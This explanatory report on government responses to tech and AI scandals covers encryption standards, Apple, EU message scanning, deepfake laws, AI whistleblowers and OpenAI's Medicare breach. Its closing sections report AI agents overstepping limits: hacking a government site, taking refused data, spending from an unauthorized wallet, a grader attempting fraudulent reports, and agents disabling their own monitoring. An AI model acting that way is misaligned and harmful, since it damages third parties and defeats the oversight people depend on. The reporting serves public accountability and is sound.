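Of the four specialists who gave separate assessments in the 2023 review, Stephen Farrell, a co-author of the declaration, is the most positive. He writes that many IETF working groups have cited the declaration to justify privacy work, and that engineers have since encrypted the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. He says work on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS, began mainly because researchers had found attacks on older versions, but its designers hid more of the opening exchange between browser and site as a fairly direct result of the leaks.

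Farrell also thinks that engineers have done much less about commercial tracking, even though their own definition covers it. He notes that they were less annoyed by the legal but invasive practices of the companies that employ many of them. Farzaneh Badii, who studies internet governance and human rights, finds no decrease in government internet shutdowns. Bruce Schneier writes that the NSA's legal powers "haven't been restricted in any way", but this overlooks the ban on bulk collection of phone records.

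Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, points out that spies tend to go around strong encryption. They can hack a phone or laptop and read messages before encryption or after decryption. This replaces one kind of surveillance with another, but most people are much better off, because hacking a million phones takes far more work than tapping one cable.

### Which standards deserved distrust

The leaks also made engineers suspicious of encryption standards that the NSA had helped to write. One was Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. NIST, the US standards agency, had approved it in 2006. It relied on two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round, the generator multiplied *Q* by its secret state *s* and released most of the result, *sQ*. Its next state came from *sP*. Anyone who knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* could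 multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP* and predict all later output.

Two Microsoft researchers described this weakness in 2007, but nobody could show that the NSA knew *d*, and their finding had little effect. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency had tampered with an encryption standard. That month NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it later withdrew it. The NSA allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use Dual_EC in its products.

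Suspicion then spread to the elliptic curves that NIST recommended for other purposes, including the one that secures much of the web. The NSA had generated each curve from a "seed" number that it never explained. Anyone could check that the curve followed from the seed, but skeptics feared the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Partly because of this fear, the IETF adopted alternative curves designed by independent cryptographers.

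Later evidence has greatly weakened that fear. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude model had traced the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a deliberately planted weakness much less plausible. Human investigators had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

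In the 1970s, many researchers similarly suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the substitution tables of the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher. Nearly twenty years later, they learned that the agency's changes had made the cipher stronger. However, the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which did weaken it. Looking for unexplained choices by the NSA was an unreliable way to tell which standards it had sabotaged, but the engineers had no better method.

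### The FBI's case against Apple

The first big legal fight over phone encryption followed a December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which a married couple killed 14 people. The FBI had a locked iPhone owned by one killer's employer. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode, including a setting that could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a very general law about court orders. Without those limits, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, at Apple's figure of 80 milliseconds per guess.

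Apple refused, arguing that the tool would endanger every iPhone and that other governments would demand the same. A judge in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a separate drug case. On 28 March, the Justice Department dropped the San Bernardino case because an outside contractor had unlocked the phone. The department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its options before going to court. A draft Senate bill that would have required companies to decrypt data on a judge's order never became law.

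### Britain's demand for Apple backups

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can issue a secret technical capability notice that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one covering encrypted iCloud data. Apple then stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn the feature off.

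The British government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in April 2025, after receiving objections from the press, campaign groups and members of Congress from both parties, including Ron Wyden and Andy Biggs. The Trump administration also objected, partly because the notice reportedly reached users outside Britain.

The government reportedly withdrew that notice and issued another for British users only (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). In August 2026 the campaign group Liberty (2026) said the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint from Apple. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the notice is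 lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

A government spokesperson said that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a fair objection to relying on companies for privacy, and Whittaker makes a version of it from the other side of the debate. But ministers issued this notice in secret and resisted confirming it for almost two years, so voters had little chance to judge it. Foreign pressure protected Apple's customers elsewhere, while new users in Britain still could not turn the feature on in late November. The government had therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling.

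### The EU's plans to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have forced providers to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call it "Chat Control". The usual method for encrypted messages is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a photo before encrypting it. Supporters say this can find known abuse images without anyone reading other messages. Opponents say the same software could search for anything a government later added to the list, and would run on the phones of people who aren't suspected of anything.

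A separate temporary law has let providers voluntarily scan unencrypted messages since 2021. The European Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, and the law lapsed a week later. In July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, after the Parliament added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain outside the law.

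The permanent law is still under negotiation. In June, leaked documents indicated that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants to limit scanning to particular suspects and known material, and to require prior approval. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to also cover new images and attempts to groom children.

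The agreement on encryption may not hold. Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning, though only by providers that chose it. Breyer (2026), a campaigner and former member of the Parliament, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages will remain in force until April 2028.

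## Sexual deepfakes and the laws that followed

AI has made it easy to produce sexual images of people who never posed for them. No AI scandal (a public revelation that an AI system, its maker or its user caused or concealed harm) has led to more binding law than these sexual deepfakes. By December 2026 the United States had made it a crime to publish them, and the EU had banned many of the tools that make them.

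### Seven years of reports

In December 2017 the website Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces on the bodies of porn performers. "Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, spread over the next few years. Euronews (2026) counts more than 705 million downloads of deepfake porn apps worldwide. Senator Dick Durbin's office said the number of nonconsensual deepfake porn videos online had grown ninefold since 2019, according to California Insider's *Senate passes bill allowing victims to sue over deepfake porn videos*.

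State legislatures acted first. In 2019 Virginia made it a crime to share fake nudes, and California let victims sue. Only about ten states had laws of this kind by late 2023. Many more states have them now, but Aikey (2026) finds the laws so inconsistent that many victims still have no meaningful remedy. In 2022 Congress let people sue over intimate images shared without their consent, but not over images made with AI.

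### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nudes of their female classmates. The same month, a boy in Aledo, Texas, did the same to Elliston Berry, who was 14, and several of her friends. Berry's mother said the images stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the company. In June 2024 Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which would make platforms remove such images within 48 hours.

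In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account behind it. X then blocked searches for her name for several days.

The Senate passed Cruz's bill without opposition in December 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The following year, Melania Trump made the bill her main cause. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May, according to Miller's *Congressional Action Against Non-Consensual Deepfake Imagery* (2026).

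The act has two parts. The first, which took effect at once, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the poster intended harm or caused it.

The second part gave platforms a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal, and to take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The duty applies to websites and apps where users can post, and the penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each ignored request counted as a violation, a site that ignored 100 of them could owe up to about $5.3 million.

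Enforcement against platforms has been modest so far. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline, and the agency does not appear to have brought a case against a platform by then. The lack of cases is weak evidence that platforms now remove images on time. Federal prosecutors have used the law's criminal provisions more, though Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays a report that questions some of their cases.

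### What civil liberties groups objected to

EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted the goal of the Take It Down Act but opposed its removal rules. A platform can be fined for leaving up an unlawful image but faces no penalty for removing a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a small company will probably delete first and may never check. Somebody could exploit this to get a news photo removed, or the work of an adult performer who consented to it. US copyright law has a similar removal system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest the removal, which the Take It Down Act does not require. The groups also feared that services with end-to-end encryption might have to weaken it to comply.

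Trump added to these worries in March 2025, when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." He appeared to be joking about how people treat him online. But the FTC decides which platforms to pursue, and since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling in June 2026, the president can fire its members at will. Selective enforcement is therefore a more serious worry now than when Congress voted.

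Supporters could cite Berry's nine months as a reason for a short deadline. This is a good argument, because fake images do most of their damage in the first days and a slower procedure with more checks would help fewer victims. But it does not explain why someone who posted a lawful image should have no right to get it restored afterward.

The act covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it. It does not ban nudification apps or give victims a right to sue.

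### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, extending a 2022 right to sue over real intimate images shared without consent. Durbin and three other senators introduced it within a week after deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended, according to TechYes (2026).

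Under the bill, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake of them, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involves sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* notes that platforms would not be liable. A lawsuit would also do little for a victim who cannot identify the maker, or whose deepfake was made by a 15-year-old classmate with no money.

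Civil liberties groups like this bill much better. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill is specific enough not to lead to censorship, and links to an endorsement from the Center for Democracy & Technology. In May 2025 an advocate who had helped write the bill told Axios (2025) that it would probably move as quickly as the Take It Down Act had.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously again on 13 January 2026, during the outcry over images made with Grok. House Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". But the bill was still stuck in the House on 17 November, when the media personality Paris Hilton came to the Capitol to campaign for it, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). It will die again if the House does not vote before this Congress ends in January.

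The most likely obstacle is the House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat and herself a target of sexual deepfakes. She has said the bill is frozen because her name is on it (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). Her account is partisan, but the conservative Daily Wire, in *Republicans love this AOC-led bill but they don't want to pass it*, cited a *Politico* report that some Republicans feared handing a victory to a possible presidential candidate.

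### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Gülen (2026) reported in *EU and UK eye investigations into X over Grok's lack of safeguards* that X was full of these images within two weeks. Euronews puts the total number of images in the millions. Some of them showed children.

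Governments reacted within days, mostly under laws they already had. The European Commission ordered xAI to preserve its documents. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. On 12 January Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue. California also began an inquiry, and on 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's rules for online platforms.

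X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said was "not a solution". By 15 January it had announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open. They came about three weeks after the flood began, far sooner than any legislature acted. But the restrictions did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a *Politico* report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

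The Take It Down Act's removal requirement did not yet apply, because platforms had until May to comply. Even if it had, victims would have had to find and report images that Grok could replace in seconds.

### The EU bans the tools

The EU's platform rules covered X because it is a large social network, but Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that they did not cover standalone nudification apps. Members of the European Parliament therefore called for a ban under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

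A suitable bill was already moving when the Grok images appeared. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI weeks earlier, in November 2025, to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw the omnibus as "an opportunity" to close the gap. Negotiators agreed on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The same law postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems by more than a year, which gave companies that wanted the delay a reason to accept the ban.

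The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not sell or launch an AI system in the EU if its purpose is to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The same rule applies to systems meant to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. Deliberately using an AI system to make this material is a violation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

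If anyone can type "remove her clothes" into an image generator and get a nude picture nearly every time, its maker would have to fix that or withdraw the product. If users could get the same result only by substantially modifying the software, the maker would probably be complying with the law. Between those cases, a lot depends on what counts as "adequate". The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have to comply before they have the final guidance.

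The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain how legislators meant the ban to work, exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary swimsuit is outside the ban. That is a large gap, because Grok became notorious partly for putting people in bathing suits. The US definition of an intimate image has a similar gap. The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate would probably face national criminal law instead.

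The German group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the ban in its brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) but asked legislators to protect legitimate uses. The recitals exempt medical simulations, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate, and safety testing. Some campaigners thought the rules placed too great a burden on victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin told Tech Policy Press (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*) that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent.

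Bans on tools face a harder legal test in the United States. Minnesota passed one in 2026, and xAI sued to block it under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Musk and nudification apps, argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that xAI deserves to win because the law is too broad.

### The fake Biden call

A different AI scandal led to a rule in less than three weeks. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. That law requires most callers to get the recipient's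 consent before using an artificial voice.

The FCC could move quickly because it needed no new law and had been asking for comments on AI calls since November 2023. The ruling also changed less than it appeared to in the headlines, since the 1991 law arguably covered cloned voices already. The ruling does not apply to fake videos or social media posts. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a separate law against faking caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025. In June of that year, the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a future defendant can contest the ruling in court.

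### How long each rule took

| Measure | Counted from | Binding from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Biden call, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
| EU nudification ban | Grok images, late December 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |
| Take It Down Act, crime | School cases, October 2023 | 19 May 2025 | 19 months |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | School cases, October 2023 | 19 May 2026 | 31 months |
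| DEFIANCE Act | Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | Not law by 17 November 2026 | Almost 34 months so far |

These times depend heavily on the starting date. Counted from the first reports in December 2017, the US criminal law took more than seven years and the EU ban took nine. Counting from the last scandal before each law makes governments seem to act quickly, because it leaves out the earlier scandals that did not lead to a law.

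### Testing the explanations

Victims whom the public could see and name, a common explanation for these laws, were not enough in 2018, when the actress Scarlett Johansson spoke publicly about fake videos of herself and no federal law followed. The schoolgirls of 2023 seem to have mattered more than the celebrities did, because they were children and their parents could lobby their own senators.

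The practice also had few defenders. Meta, Snap and X all endorsed the Take It Down Act, which mainly required them to remove content. Musk's companies were much less cooperative when Minnesota targeted the tools used to make deepfakes, and xAI went to court. Opposition therefore depends on whom a rule burdens, even when nearly everyone condemns the harm.

Having a text ready explains the speed of these responses better than having a narrow target does. The FCC had a statute from 1991, the EU had the omnibus, and Cruz's bill had already passed the Senate once before its quick success in 2025. A narrow target helps, but the DEFIANCE Act has the narrowest of all, since it burdens neither platforms nor toolmakers, and it has moved more slowly.

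The DEFIANCE Act has all four advantages and has passed the Senate twice without a recorded objection, yet it is not law. The Take It Down Act had the same advantages when it died in the House in 2024. It passed a few months later, after the first lady backed it and her husband's party controlled both chambers. The four advantages explain why almost nobody votes against these bills, but not whether House leaders will schedule a vote, which in both cases seems to have depended on who would get the credit.

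## Secrecy agreements and misbehaving agents at AI companies

Anyone could see the images that Grok posted on X, but much of what can go wrong with AI happens inside companies, and outsiders find out only if an employee or the company tells them. Two scandals at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested how governments respond to such cases. In May 2024 reporters revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize it. In June 2026 one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website, and the company took almost three months to tell the government.

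### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose company equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

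Bad publicity led OpenAI to back down within a week, without action by a court or regulator. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company told former employees that they would keep their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

The retreat dealt with criticism but left confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the employees involved nothing illegal. The signatories asked companies for anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public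 after those channels had failed.

In July insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get its permission before taking concerns to regulators. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that broke this rule, and it has fined private companies too. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

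That October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy had few specific guarantees and pointed out that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at any time, and they could lose large future payouts.

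### What California's law protects

California's legislature was already considering whistleblower protection for AI workers when the Vox story appeared. The protection was part of SB 1047, a bill that would also have made AI companies liable for some harms. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which focused on transparency and whistleblowers. Anthropic supported SB 53, and no individual AI company openly opposed it.

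The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to silence certain employees, or punishing them for reporting a problem. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

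*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects and weakened its safeguards. The final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while SB 1047 had defined employees more broadly. An engineer who comes across a dangerous result while working on something else probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

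SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not those who go to a journalist. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, so the law would not have helped him much. It would probably not help with most product-safety disputes either. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says the firing was unrelated to her objections and accuses her of discrimination, which she denies. Concerns about a product's effect on children would rarely meet the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

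### How Snowden's position compares

Snowden had even less protection. A 2012 presidential directive protected intelligence employees who reported wrongdoing through official channels, but it largely left out contractors like Snowden, who worked for Booz Allen Hamilton. Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors in January 2018, in the same law that renewed Section 702 without a warrant requirement.

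That change would not have covered giving documents to newspapers. Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two offenses under the Espionage Act, and US courts do not let defendants in such cases argue that a leak served the public. In 2019 a federal judge also ruled that he had broken his secrecy agreements by publishing a memoir without letting the CIA and NSA review it, and the government later won a judgment for more than $5 million of his earnings. OpenAI's agreements also relied on the threat of losing money, but the company dropped that threat once it became embarrassing.

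AI employees who speak out risk their jobs and savings, but usually not prison. Like Snowden, though, they often cannot easily report what they see as a crime. The FISA Court had approved the phone program, and no law forbids many of the dangers that AI researchers worry about. SB 53 solves this problem only for catastrophic risks.

The *Transformer* article, whose writer worked on *The Guardian*'s Snowden coverage, says that whistleblowers usually turn to the press as a last resort, after trying official channels. Neither the 2018 change nor SB 53 protects whistleblowers who go to the press, although press coverage set off the reforms after 2013 and forced OpenAI's retreat in 2024.

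### The federal bills

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, in every state. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. The bill has no 50-person threshold. A worker who won a case could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

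In late 2025 *Transformer* wrote that such protections were unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of them, and the bill will die in January unless it passes first.

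A broader Senate bill, which Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating in September 2026, could also affect whistleblowers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a Semafor report that the senators' main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If the override covered SB 53 and the federal bill had no whistleblower section, AI workers would lose the protection they gained in 2025.

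### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance program Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

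Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

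The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had made the breach public by 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response.

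OpenAI set up a public page for incidents involving its agents after they hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. It published six cases in mid-September, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October there were 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and the company had taken months to discover or disclose them.

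One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. Another made a cryptocurrency payment from a wallet its testers had not given it. Both wrote down doubts about whether this was right, then went ahead. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. Four days after the count reached 19, the company described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

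OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and that it monitors all of that activity for misbehavior. The 19 cases are a minimum, since they include only what the company looked for, found and chose to publish. A rival that published nothing would look safer, which is a good reason not to leave reporting to the companies.

### Australia's planned law

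On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and set mandatory standards for companies that develop the most advanced models. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent checks of their models, which the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out
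- publish information about their safety frameworks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior"

The regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the government had not said how large they would be. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it ordered after the breach. One is to consider changing the criminal law, possibly with a new "failure to prevent" offense, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has a similar offense for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. The new offense could apply where hacking laws don't, because those laws usually require somebody to have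 intended the unauthorized access, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. In September the government was considering law enforcement action, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). By November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026).

The government had published proposals for national AI standards by 18 September, apparently before the prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach, so the idea of mandatory reporting did not come from the breach. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the Australian journalist who writes as cmwlsn (2026) was pleasantly surprised that the proposals included safety rules for advanced models. The scandal probably made those rules stricter and easier to justify.

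The EU and California already require AI companies to report some incidents, so Albanese overstated when he called Australia the "first mover". The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026, normally within 15 days of discovery, but it mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, so a broader Australian duty would still add something.

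A reporting duty would not have revealed the breach quickly, though. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had documented it, and a law whose deadline runs from discovery can shorten only the remaining time. The standards would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice breaches.

### Assessors, declarations and a compact

While legislatures deliberated, the companies gave some outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes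 independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its assessors to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them, whereas an AI company can presumably end its arrangement with assessors or decline to renew it. Still, assessors with this much access can learn things that the public cannot. In an October review of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version had led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

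On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

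On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants to negotiate it during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact might therefore delay binding rules in Britain.

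### Which responses are binding

The table sorts the responses by their legal force in early December 2026.

| Response | Form | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements | Company decision | It freed former staff but set no rule for other companies |
| OpenAI's whistleblowing policy | Company policy | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill | No |
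| Senate AI safety bill | Draft | No |
| Australia's regulator, standards and possible new offense | Planned legislation | No, expected in 2027 |
| OpenAI's incident page | Company practice | No |
| Embedded assessors | Agreements with evaluators | Only on companies that choose to sign |
| Paris Call | Declaration | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | No |

SB 53 is the only new law on the list, so it passes the first test for a lasting constraint, which is adoption. It is less than a year old, and no public evidence yet shows whether it has changed how AI companies treat employees who raise concerns. The Australian plans are much newer than the federal whistleblower bill, so it would be unfair to count them as a failure. The Australian government controls their timing and has publicly promised to pass them.

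### How often governments step in

Two scandals at one company cannot show what usually happens. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. A language model listed the responses reported in the articles and found some for 6,902 entries. It then gave nearly all of those entries up to five labels each, from 32 types of response in eight categories, ranging from technical fixes and audits to lawsuits, compensation and denial.

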